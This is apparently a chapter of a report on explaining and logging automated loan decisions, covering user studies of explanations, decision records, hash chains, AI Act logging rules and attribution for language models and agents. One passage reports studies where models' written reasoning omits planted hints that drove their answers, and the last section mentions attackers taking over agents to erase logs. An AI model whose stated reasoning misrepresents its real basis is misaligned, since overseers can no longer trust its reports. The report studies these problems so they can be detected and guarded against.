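Error detection matters most to the lender, and the evidence on it is discouraging. In the apartment study, people who saw the model's coefficients were worse than those who didn't at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suspected that the extra information distracted them.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found something similar among professionals. They asked 457 clinicians to judge why patients were struggling to breathe. Some of the models were deliberately biased. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model.

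| Help given to the clinician | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, so an attentive reader could have noticed the problem. Yet the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians judged short written cases in an online survey, and they might be more careful with a patient in front of them. Heat maps are also harder to check than a sentence about a missed payment. The results show that a lender shouldn't count on a loan officer to spot a faulty model from a visual explanation, though other kinds of explanation may still work.

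**Decision accuracy.** In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people and a model do better together than either alone. More than a thousand crowd workers judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. In some tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

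*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People did considerably better with a model than without one (a standardised effect of 0.64), but a person and a model together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.23). Whether the model explained its advice made no significant difference. The experiments cover very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so the average could hide some explanations that work well.

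*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it leads to. It counts something as an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight. The paper is mainly about deep neural networks, but the test also suits the loan officer. An explanation that doesn't change which refusals she confirms helps her only if she needs it to write the letter.

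A lender can run this test itself by randomly assigning officers to see either scores alone or scores with explanations, and planting known mistakes in the applications, including missed payments that belong to someone else. It needs about 40 judgements of planted mistakes in each group to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 60%. If only one application in ten contains a mistake, that means 400 applications per group. Planting mistakes in more of them would shorten the trial, but the officers would soon become more suspicious than usual.

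The format should also suit the reader. *Why do explanations fail?* describes a design workshop for a diagnostic tool in which many doctors preferred alternative hypotheses to the developers' feature attributions. Similarly, a counterfactual phrased as an instruction, such as "This refusal depends on one report from one bureau; check it", may help the loan officer more than a bar chart of three feature attributions.

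### Explanations as corroborating evidence

Even if explanations can mislead reviewers, an organisation can use them as long as it doesn't base a safety claim on them alone. Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes such an arrangement for Britain's National Health Service in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*. The proposal isn't NHS policy.

NHS software must meet two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how staff control it, and a safety case, which gives the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gigiu objects that the standards suit predictable software and don't define what evidence of a model's reasoning should look like. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the hazard log and safety case at five points, from identifying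 hazards to monitoring the system in use.

A simulated model that warns of sepsis illustrates the procedure. SHAP values averaged over many patients show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. Staff record this as a hazard and carry out a failure mode and effects analysis. The developers then add data and retrain the model. After retraining, SHAP values show a better balance, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match what clinicians expect. Both results go into the safety case. Once the model is in use, staff monitor the explanations for changes that might mean its behaviour has drifted.

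Gigiu calls this evidence "corroborative rather than conclusive" and says it should be read alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, partly because SHAP and LIME results can vary between runs. The first half of the sepsis example fits that description well. An odd pattern in the SHAP values gives staff a reason to look for missed patients, and looking does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

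The second half is weaker because a more balanced chart doesn't show that the retrained model misses fewer patients, and the example reports no figures for missed cases before or after retraining. An explanation can also match clinicians' expectations without being faithful to the model. To treat the hazard as resolved, staff would have to test the model on patients with unusual symptoms and count the ones it missed.

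Gigiu also suggests different versions for different readers, with short explanations for clinicians, audit trails for safety officers and technical diagnostics for developers. Gigiu wants explanations to include the model's uncertainty. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a working hospital. Gigiu recommends starting with lower-risk tools, such as software for clinical documentation, before moving on to diagnosis.

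The lender could divide the work on refusals in the same way. If an explanation shows that a refusal depended on the missed payment, the loan officer has a good reason to open the bureau's report before she signs. She still has to read the report to find out whose payment it was.

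## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

To find out whose missed payment led to a refusal, a loan officer has to know which credit report the lender used. If the applicant complains in December about a decision from March, the bureau may have corrected her file and the vendor may have replaced its model. A decision log preserves what the lender used at the time, but only if each record holds enough for another person to reconstruct the decision.

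### One record, field by field

Suppose the lender's own software converts each application into the three features before sending them to the vendor. It sets D = 1 if debts exceed half of annual income, M = 1 if a bureau reports a payment missed in the past 12 months, and H = 1 if the oldest account is less than three years old. The record for the applicant who scored 0.75 could look like this:

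| Field | Entry | What nobody could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ID | L-2026-0418 | Match the refusal letter to this record |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Tell which settings and bureau data applied |
| Raw input | Debts £18,000; income £30,000; payment missed in November 2025 (bureau report B-5521); oldest account July 2024 | Trace M = 1 back to the report |
| Preprocessing version | 7 | Check why debts of 60% of income count as high |
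| Transformed input | D = 1, M = 1, H = 1 | Tell a preprocessing fault from a model fault |
| Model version | Vendor's version 3 | Choose the right model to rerun |
| Score | 0.75 | Notice that a rerun gives a different score |
| Threshold and rules | Decline above 0.50; rule set 12 | Get from the score to the outcome |
| Proposed outcome | Decline | Notice a human override |
| Human action | Officer 27 confirmed at 11:05; no override | Find out who made the final decision |
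| Final action | Declined; letter sent 13 March | Check that the lender did what it had decided |
| Explanation | Debt 0.35, missed payment 0.25, short history 0.05 | See what the officer saw |
| Explanation settings | Marginal SHAP for the score; exact, so no seed; background data version 1 (one applicant with no problems) | Recompute the explanation |

The record contains both the raw input and the transformed values that the vendor's model received. The raw values allow someone to check the conversion. D = 1 alone doesn't distinguish debts of 51% of income from debts of 300%. The raw input should also mark any value that the software filled in.

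If officer 27 had overridden the model, the record would also need to include the reason. Recorded times are useful even when the officer agrees with the model. An officer who confirms 200 refusals in a row, spending no more than three seconds on each, is probably not reviewing them. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, the lender may then be making automated decisions even if a person signs the letters.

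### Replaying the refusal

Someone who has never seen the case can now replay it in five steps.

1. Run preprocessing version 7 on the raw input. Debts are 60% of income, the missed payment was four months old, and the oldest account was 20 months old, so D = M = H = 1, as recorded.
2. Run version 3 on those values. The score is 0.75, as recorded.
3. Apply rule set 12. Since 0.75 is above 0.50, the proposed outcome is a refusal, as recorded.
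4. Compare the proposed outcome with the officer's action and the letter. All three agree.
5. Recompute the SHAP values against version 1 of the background data. They are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, as recorded.

The record holds the result of each step, so the first mismatch narrows down the fault. Suppose the preprocessing version were missing from the record, and the lender had since moved to version 8, which counts debts as high only above 65% of income. A replay from the raw input would give D = 0, a score of 0.25 and an approval. Staff might conclude that the March refusal was a mistake, although the software had correctly applied the rules of the time.

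The lender also has to decide how closely a replayed score must match the original. Different hardware or software libraries can change the last few decimal places of a real model's score, so a team may want to allow a difference, but it should be very small. For case 2270 in Han's test, the refreshed model's score would have counted as a match for the old model's at a tolerance of 0.01, even though the two models made different decisions.

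A replay repeats any error in the input, so it can match the log at every step even if the missed payment was someone else's. Somebody has to open report B-5521 to find that error, so the log needs to record the raw input's source as well as its value.

A record that names "version 3" of a model is of little use if nobody can run that version any more. The lender has to archive its preprocessing code, rule sets and background data for as long as it keeps the records. It also needs a contract that obliges the vendor to keep old versions of the model running. The lender can check whether the reported version is accurate by submitting the same set of test applications every day. If the scores change while the vendor still reports version 3, the vendor has changed something without saying so. The lender in this invented example could submit all eight possible applications, but a lender with a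 realistic model would have to choose a few hundred and might miss a change that affects none of them.

If a model's output depends partly on chance, the record also needs the random values from that run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) requires this for systems that act in several steps. Without those values, an investigator who finds that a step had no overall effect can't tell whether it did nothing or had two opposite effects that cancelled out.

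### Formats that already exist

Much of this information may already exist in separate systems. Solozobov (2026) calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. Machine-learning software logs the model, rule engines log the rules, and monitoring tools log the system's health. Governance frameworks such as the AI Act prescribe what to record but do not supply a format. The focus groups described much the same problem when they reported gaps at team boundaries.

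An experiment tracker such as MLflow keeps the settings, results and files from training runs. The vendor could use it to find out which data and settings produced version 3, which would help if the model itself turned out to be faulty. But the training history contains nothing about this applicant, the lender's threshold or officer 27.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. It traces a request from one service to the next, so it might show that the bureau lookup took 180 milliseconds and the vendor call took 95. If the lookup timed out and the software used an old report instead, staff would probably find out from the trace. The lender's developers can attach D, M, H and the score to the trace, but the standard doesn't require them to. According to Solozobov, OpenTelemetry can show what happened in a system but not whether the decision process was adequate.

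W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, links *entities* (such as a report or a score), *activities* (such as running a model) and *agents* (people, organisations or software). In the applicant's case, the letter was derived from the decision, which the activity "apply rule set 12" generated using the score. The activity "run version 3" generated the score using M = 1, which was derived from report B-5521, for which the bureau was responsible. An investigator can follow these links back from the letter to the bureau, a path that a flat record can't show as clearly.

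In 2020, Huynh and colleagues used PROV to trace automated decisions back to their exact inputs and to the people or systems responsible. Their software turned the PROV graph into plain-language explanations intended to meet the GDPR's transparency requirements. The explanations could show an applicant that a particular bureau report had contributed to the decision, but not how much it had raised her score, because the graph treats the model as a single step with inputs and an output. PROV also has no class for the reasons behind an action, and developers have to add code at every step to produce the graph's links.

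Solozobov's own proposal, the Decision Event Schema (DES), puts everything about one decision in a single record. It has six groups of fields:

- the inputs and their sources
- the model or rules applied
- links to other systems
- signs of quality, such as confidence and missing data
- any human override
- times and protection against tampering

The record of an override must include the original output, the new output, the time, the person responsible and the reason. The schema has no dedicated field for SHAP values, so the lender would have to add its own. Solozobov notes that explaining a machine-learning model takes methods beyond the schema's scope.

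| Format | What it follows | What it gives the lender | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | A training run | How the vendor produced version 3 | The applicant's inputs, the threshold and the officer |
| OpenTelemetry | A request between services | Which services ran, when, and whether they failed | Inputs and outcome, unless developers add them |
| W3C PROV | Links between data, steps and people | The path from the bureau's report to the letter | Standard fields for a score, threshold or override |
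| DES | One decision | One record for inputs, rules, output and override | A dedicated place for the explanation |

DES is the closest of the four to the lender's record, but there is little evidence yet about how well it works. The paper is an independent researcher's preprint. Solozobov compared DES with more than 25 existing formats and estimated its speed from other systems' published benchmarks, but did not measure a working DES system. Solozobov concludes that only DES covers all four kinds of information. However, some of the comparison's criteria, such as resistance to particular kinds of decay in the evidence, come from Solozobov's own earlier framework, so other formats were unlikely to meet them.

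A lender doesn't need to adopt any of these formats in full. The most useful step is to create the decision ID at the start and pass it to every system involved. Staff can then collect the bureau report, the vendor's log and the officer's action for L-2026-0418, even if each system uses a different format.

### Full, sampled and minimal records

DES requires only ten fields in every record: the schema version, decision ID, type of decision, type of logic, output, whether anyone overrode it, time, sequence number, hash chain and level of detail. A minimal record of the applicant's case would show that a machine-learning model declined application L-2026-0418 on 12 March and that nobody overrode the decision. It would not include the inputs or the model version, so nobody could use it to replay the decision.

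Solozobov suggests three levels of detail, with estimated sizes.

| Level | Size per record | Contents | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 200–500 bytes | The required fields | Every decision |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | Also the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | Decisions that exceed a risk level or trigger an alert |
| Full | 5–20 KB | All six groups of fields | High-stakes or unusual decisions |

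"Sampled" here means selected by risk, not at random. With either method, the lender has to guess in advance which decisions people will later question. The applicant's case would probably have looked routine, with a score far above the threshold, no missing data and an officer who agreed. The software could not detect the error in her file, so no alert would have triggered a fuller record.

Shorter records are faster to write and need less storage, which matters much more to some organisations than to others. Solozobov estimates that a simple tamper-evident log could write 3 to 13 full records per second. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would need less than six minutes of daily computing time, and at 20 KB each, a year of full records would take up about 7.3 GB, which fits on a memory stick. A payment company that checks 10,000 transactions per second would produce about 17 TB of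 full records a day, so it has a good reason to be selective about what it records.

A lender should therefore keep full records of all its decisions, including approvals, so that reviewers can check whether it treated similar applicants alike. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision and the full level after an alert or an override. Random samples are still useful for monitoring, for example to estimate how often replays fail, but they don't help an applicant whose decision wasn't in the sample.

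### Storing explanations or recomputing them

Storing an explanation preserves what the officer or the applicant saw. If officer 27 confirmed the refusal after seeing a chart that listed debt first, an investigator needs that chart, even if the chart was misleading. Three attributions take up almost no space, and they remain readable after the vendor shuts down version 3.

Staff who recompute an explanation can change the baseline, try a different method or test whether the applicant would have been approved without the missed payment. But they need the original model, background data and software version, and the seed if the method uses sampling. With newer background data, the leading reason could change from debt to the missed payment, and staff might wrongly suspect that someone had altered the record.

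The lender should store every explanation that a person used or received, together with its settings and the exact wording of the letter, and compute the others on request. Computing them all in advance could be very expensive. At $600 per KernelSHAP explanation, explaining 1,000 applications would cost $600,000 a day if the lender received that many daily.

When staff compute an explanation of the March decision in December, they should label it as a new record and link it to that decision. If they add it to the original record, a later reader may think that officer 27 saw it in March.

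### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence in a dispute if the lender can rewrite it undetected. Hash chains make alterations visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the text almost always gives a different code. In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the record's contents and the previous record's hash.

In this toy version, the software multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the score in hundredths, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first record uses 0 as the previous hash.

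| Record | Original score | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 0.75 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 37 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 90 |

The alteration changes the hash of record 2 and therefore the hash of record 3. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that the stored hashes no longer match the records. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

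Someone who controls the whole log can change record 2 and then recalculate every later hash, so the altered chain looks consistent. To make such changes detectable, the lender can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. If someone later changes a record that hash covers, the recalculated hash won't match the auditor's copy. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey published a design in which the secret keys change from entry to entry, so an intruder can't alter earlier entries without detection. The intruder can still delete records or add false new ones.

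A valid chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a colleague confirmed the refusal while logged in as officer 27, the entry names the wrong person, but the chain is still valid. The chain also can't reveal a decision that never reached the log. To check for missing records, the lender can compare the number of refusal letters it sent each month with the number of refusals in the log.

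Corrections must follow the same rule. When the bureau admits that the missed payment belonged to someone else, staff should leave M = 1 in the March record, because version 3 received that value. They should add a new record with the correction, the date and the original decision ID. The log then shows what the lender believed in March and when it learned of the error.

### Retention, access and personal data

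A complete decision log contains a great deal of private information. To limit this, DES stores personal input values as hashes by default. Anyone who has the original application can check that it matches the record. But version 3 cannot run on hashes, so a replay also needs the original values, which the lender has to store somewhere else.

A plain hash may not hide the values. With three yes-or-no features, an employee could hash all eight possible combinations and see which one matches the applicant's record. Dates of birth and income bands are almost as easy to guess. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the employee doesn't have the key.

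Deleting an old record breaks a hash chain. One solution is to encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and store the key outside the log. When the retention period ends, the lender destroys the key. The encrypted text stays in place and the hashes still match, but nobody can read the data. Solozobov lists this method as one way to reconcile a tamper-evident log with the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and erasure.

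The lender also has to decide who can use the log. The decision software should be able to add records but not change them. Loan officers need the records of their own cases, and auditors need every record. Nobody whose actions appear in the log should be able to delete records. The vendor needs only the inputs and scores for its own model, so the lender has no reason to send it the names of the applicant or loan officer.

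The retention period should reflect how long people have to complain or sue. If the lender kept records for only six months, it would delete the March record in September, before the applicant complains in December. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying her of the decision.

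### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* confirms. Two other provisions cover how long companies keep the logs.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
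|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, here the vendor | Build a system that can record events automatically |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, here the lender | Keep the logs for the same minimum period |

Both retention duties cover only logs that the company controls, and other EU or national laws can set different periods. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on their internal governance keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. In this example, the vendor's log might contain D, M, H and the score, while the lender's contains the bureau report, the threshold and the officer's action. Each company could then comply with its own duty and still lack some of the records needed to replay the decision.

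The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties and the classification rules from 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include all three provisions, now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

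Mahale points out that Article 86 kept its original date, so for about 16 months an applicant could have a right to an explanation while nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the logs that would support it. The GDPR right to an explanation doesn't depend on these dates, so a lender that waits until December 2027 to start logging may already be unable to answer some applicants properly.

### What Article 12 leaves open

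Article 12 gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. Reconstructing a decision about one person isn't among them. A log of daily refusal rates, error messages and version changes might serve all three purposes without containing any applicant's inputs.

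The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, these systems must log at least four things: when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The equivalents for a loan would be the time, the bureau report, D, M and H, and officer 27. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring, so the provider has to decide which events matter.

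Article 12 also doesn't specify the file format, the level of detail or whether anyone must keep an old model in working order. Solozobov describes the Act as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the wording Solozobov quotes from Article 12 requires only automatic recording. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-evident logs as a compliance check under human oversight, and bases the check on a professional manual for auditors. A hash chain is good practice, but a lender shouldn't assume that Article 12 alone makes one compulsory.

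Solozobov argues that a minimal DES record satisfies Article 12's requirement for automatic recording. If that is right, a log could meet the requirement even if it omitted the inputs and the model version, which are needed to replay a decision.

### The unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards on subjects including record-keeping. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*.

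Between November 2025 and February 2026, national standards bodies voted on a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). According to VDE's summary, the draft covers logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The logs include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs, but much of the listed information concerns errors, such as error codes, retries and fallback procedures. A loan refusal based on a stranger's missed payment would produce no error code. The draft includes a sample data structure but prescribes no fixed format, so two lenders could both follow it and keep very different records.

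The European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (draft, May 2026), builds on the international one and connects it to the AI Act. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. For the lender, both a new threshold and a bureau update that fails to arrive would be events. The provider has to decide how much traceability the system needs and which events to log, partly by analysing how the system could cause harm. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take much longer than six months.

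The draft defines traceability more narrowly than a lender might expect. For the purposes of Article 12, the logs must provide "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender could meet that definition by proving that version 3 was working normally in March and scoring loan applications as intended, but might still be unable to say which bureau report produced the applicant's M = 1.

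*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication, and the standards portal StandICT still lists it as one. A lender should check ISO's catalogue before relying on that status. CEN had sent prEN 18229-1 to its national members on 28 May for comment, and a later list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still shows it as under development.

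CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. The standards bodies then deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, it could be published sooner than usual, but its first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

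A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be listed. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. With a similar delay of about three months, it would take legal effect around the end of August, leaving providers about three months to adapt their systems before Article 12 applies to credit scoring.

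## Explaining and logging language models and agents

Version 3 takes three yes-or-no features and returns one number. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching a database or sending a letter, and it may take dozens of steps before the applicant gets a response. The lender still has to explain and replay the decision, but must first settle what counts as a feature and which output to explain.

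Suppose the lender replaces version 3 with a language model. In the prompt, the lender asks whether to approve or decline the application and gives the applicant's file in 24 words: "Debts are £18,000 and income is £30,000. A credit bureau reported a missed payment in November 2025. The oldest account dates from July 2024." The model outputs "decline" and drafts a letter.

### Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

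SHAP and LIME both work on text that has been divided into units, such as passages, sentences, words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Each unit is a yes-or-no feature, either present or absent. With SHAP, staff could treat the three sentences as features, run the model on all eight versions of the file and apply Shapley's formula to the results. With LIME, they would run the model on randomly shortened versions and fit a weighted sum to the results.

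Both methods explain a number. Staff could choose the probability the model assigns to the word "decline", the answer itself, or the similarity between the new letter and the original. These invented results show how much the choice matters.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "decline" | Answer | Similarity of the letter to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | decline | 1.00 |
| Debts and income | 0.30 | approve | 0.55 |
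| Missed payment | 0.60 | decline | 0.70 |
| Oldest account | 0.89 | decline | 0.70 |

Removing the missed payment lowers the probability by 0.30 but leaves the answer unchanged. If we measure influence by how much the letter changes, the oldest account matters as much as the missed payment, but only because removing the account stops the letter from mentioning it. The probability can show influence even when the answer stays the same, but only the answer shows which change would have got her approved.

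Each extra unit doubles the number of versions, because every existing version can include it or leave it out, so n units have 2ⁿ versions. The file's 24 words would need 16,777,216 runs, which would cost about $168,000 at one cent each. For a 300-word file, the number of runs has 91 digits. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models' predictions from financial text, names this amount of computation as a notable limitation. Staff can reduce it by starting with whole sentences and splitting only the one that interests them into words. The ten words about the missed payment and the two other sentences make 12 units, which need 4,096 runs. The ten words' values may not add up to the sentence's earlier value, because Shapley's formula now averages over different groups.

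*TokenShapley* (2025) replaces sampling with a lookup. It stores each token of a source text with the words before it, finds the stored entries closest to each token of the answer, and calculates exact Shapley values for that lookup. These values can show which part of a document supports a statement in the answer. But they describe the lookup, and the language model may have reached its answer in another way.

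Randomness is a further problem. Shapley's conditions assume that the same input always gives the same output, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*. If a model answers "decline" in 80% of runs, the share measured over ten runs is typically off by about 13 percentage points, so a sentence that the model ignores can receive credit by chance. The attributions still add up if staff run each version of the input once and reuse the result, but they may not if staff rerun a version whenever the calculation needs it.

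Deleting words also produces texts that nobody would write. If LIME deletes "never" from "She has never missed a payment", it reverses the meaning. Other deletions leave fragments such as "Debts and income £30,000". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) objects that the model was not trained on such inputs, which is also a criticism made of marginal SHAP. Removing whole sentences usually leaves a readable file. Replacing a sentence with "payment history not supplied" also keeps the file realistic, but the model may treat the gap as a warning sign.

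*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the measured effects of interventions for 116 features inside a model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into parts. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the effects in a linear setting and 0.28 with a neural network, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. SHAP therefore indicated only weakly which features mattered and did not reliably indicate whether they pushed the output up or down. The study did not test words in a prompt, which may behave differently, but staff should still remove a sentence and run the model again before telling an applicant that it counted against her.

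### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The lender's model might write: "Debts are 60% of income, which is high. There is also a recent missed payment. Together these make default likely." A loan officer can check the 60% against the file, and the text mentions the joint effect, which SHAP values do not show separately. The steps can also affect the answer, because the model processes them as input when it writes the rest.

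Ordinary training doesn't require the reasoning steps a model writes to match the computation that produces its answer. A model can output "decline" because of one detail while its written reasoning cites another. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) studied 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, after Chen and colleagues had found low rates of acknowledgement in proprietary ones. The rate depended heavily on the hint. It was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency, 53.9% for those that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, and 77.7% and 79.4% for two kinds of rule-breaking hint. The paper had predicted that one of these two would be among the least acknowledged. Rates also varied by 50 percentage points between models.

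The hints that models acknowledged least often are similar to remarks that could easily appear in a loan file, such as "a colleague has already recommended refusal". If the lender's model behaved like the average model in the consistency test, its reasoning would leave out such a remark about two times in three. These rates come from planted hints, so they don't measure how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary cases.

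If the model's reasoning mentions the colleague's remark, staff have a good reason to remove the remark from the input and run the model several more times. The remark may still have decided the case even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The log should store the reasoning as text that the model produced, separately from any reason that staff have tested.

### Language models built to be interpretable

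According to Madsen and colleagues, explanations computed after training are unreliable because training rewards only prediction. Training doesn't create variables that both determine the prediction and have a meaning people can name. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, may detect information about debt that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder may find a component that describes the activity well but doesn't affect the answer.

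The team, from the company Guide Labs, therefore built such variables into the training of the language model Steerling-8B. The method has three main parts.

1. Software called Atlas tagged millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts. A trained annotator then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text with them.
2. A concept module sits just before the model's last layer. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum: known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder. The unknown concepts are ones that the model develops during training and that have no labels.
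3. During training, the software hides random tokens and the model has to fill them in. The model therefore learns to handle a marker that means "no information here", which staff can later use in place of a deleted word.

If the lender used such a model, it might find that "decline" scored 5.0, of which 2.1 came from a concept named "payment default", 1.4 from "debt burden", 1.0 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. These figures are invented, but the real contributions also add up to the score, with no sampling error.

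Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, 4% of them in the concept module. Its main training run used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reported performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The later paper compares it with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The peer averages below are calculated from the paper's scores.

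| | Steerling-8B | Average of the peers | Best peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The paper says that the base model comes within about 10% of its peers, and the first row roughly supports that. Instruction tuning is the further training that makes a model follow requests, so a lender would use the tuned version, which is 26% behind its peers. Some of the gap probably comes from the smaller training budget. To isolate the concept module's effect on performance, the team trained smaller models with and without it. They report a small drop that stayed constant over a thousandfold range of computation.

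The concept module accounts for 89% of the tuned model's output, measured by the size of the contributions. That figure includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one, so a person can't tell from it how much of an answer has a readable explanation. In a small blind test, people rated Atlas's concept names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. Instruction tuning increased the measured overlap between known and unknown concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes their contributions harder to interpret separately.

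In *Steerling-8B*, each concept's contribution is part of the sum that determines the next token. This largely addresses a forum commenter's worry that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts had no effect on its decisions. A more serious problem is leakage, where a concept carries information not indicated by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. At the lender, "payment default" might partly encode a postcode, in which case the attribution would be numerically exact but misleading.

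The exact sum also covers only the last part of the computation. It shows that "payment default" raised the score for "decline", but not what in the file activated that concept. The team uses Integrated Gradients to find that out, starting from the "no information" marker. The model has learned to handle the marker and the real word, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates blends of the two, which never occur in training.

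All these results come from the developer, and a lender can't add the method to a model it rents because it requires training a new model. In the first attempt, about a third of the concepts in one test stayed inactive after the main training run, however strongly the team tried to switch them on, so the team had to add another training phase.

### What an agent's trace has to add

Suppose the lender now divides the work among three agents. One finds the applicant's bureau report, another recommends a decision, and a third writes and sends the letter. The record of a single decision described earlier covers inputs, versions, outputs and human actions. A trace of these agents also needs the following:

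| Addition | Example | What nobody could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The file, plus the instruction "treat any missed payment as serious" | See everything the model received |
| Retrieved documents | Bureau report B-5521, as it stood that day | Find the source of the missed payment |
| Tool calls and results | A search by surname and birth year returned two people | Notice that the agent picked the wrong one |
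| Permissions | The letter agent could send refusals without approval until 31 March | Tell whether anyone had authorised the letter |
| Handoffs | "Missed payment, November 2025", sent by the first agent to the second | Find where information changed or disappeared |

*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, records the user's original request separately from the prompt the model receives, because software often adds instructions in between. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of delegated permissions as it stood at each call, since the final permission doesn't show who granted what. It says that links between documents, calls and results take the most resources to store and search. It also recommends tamper-resistant logs, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

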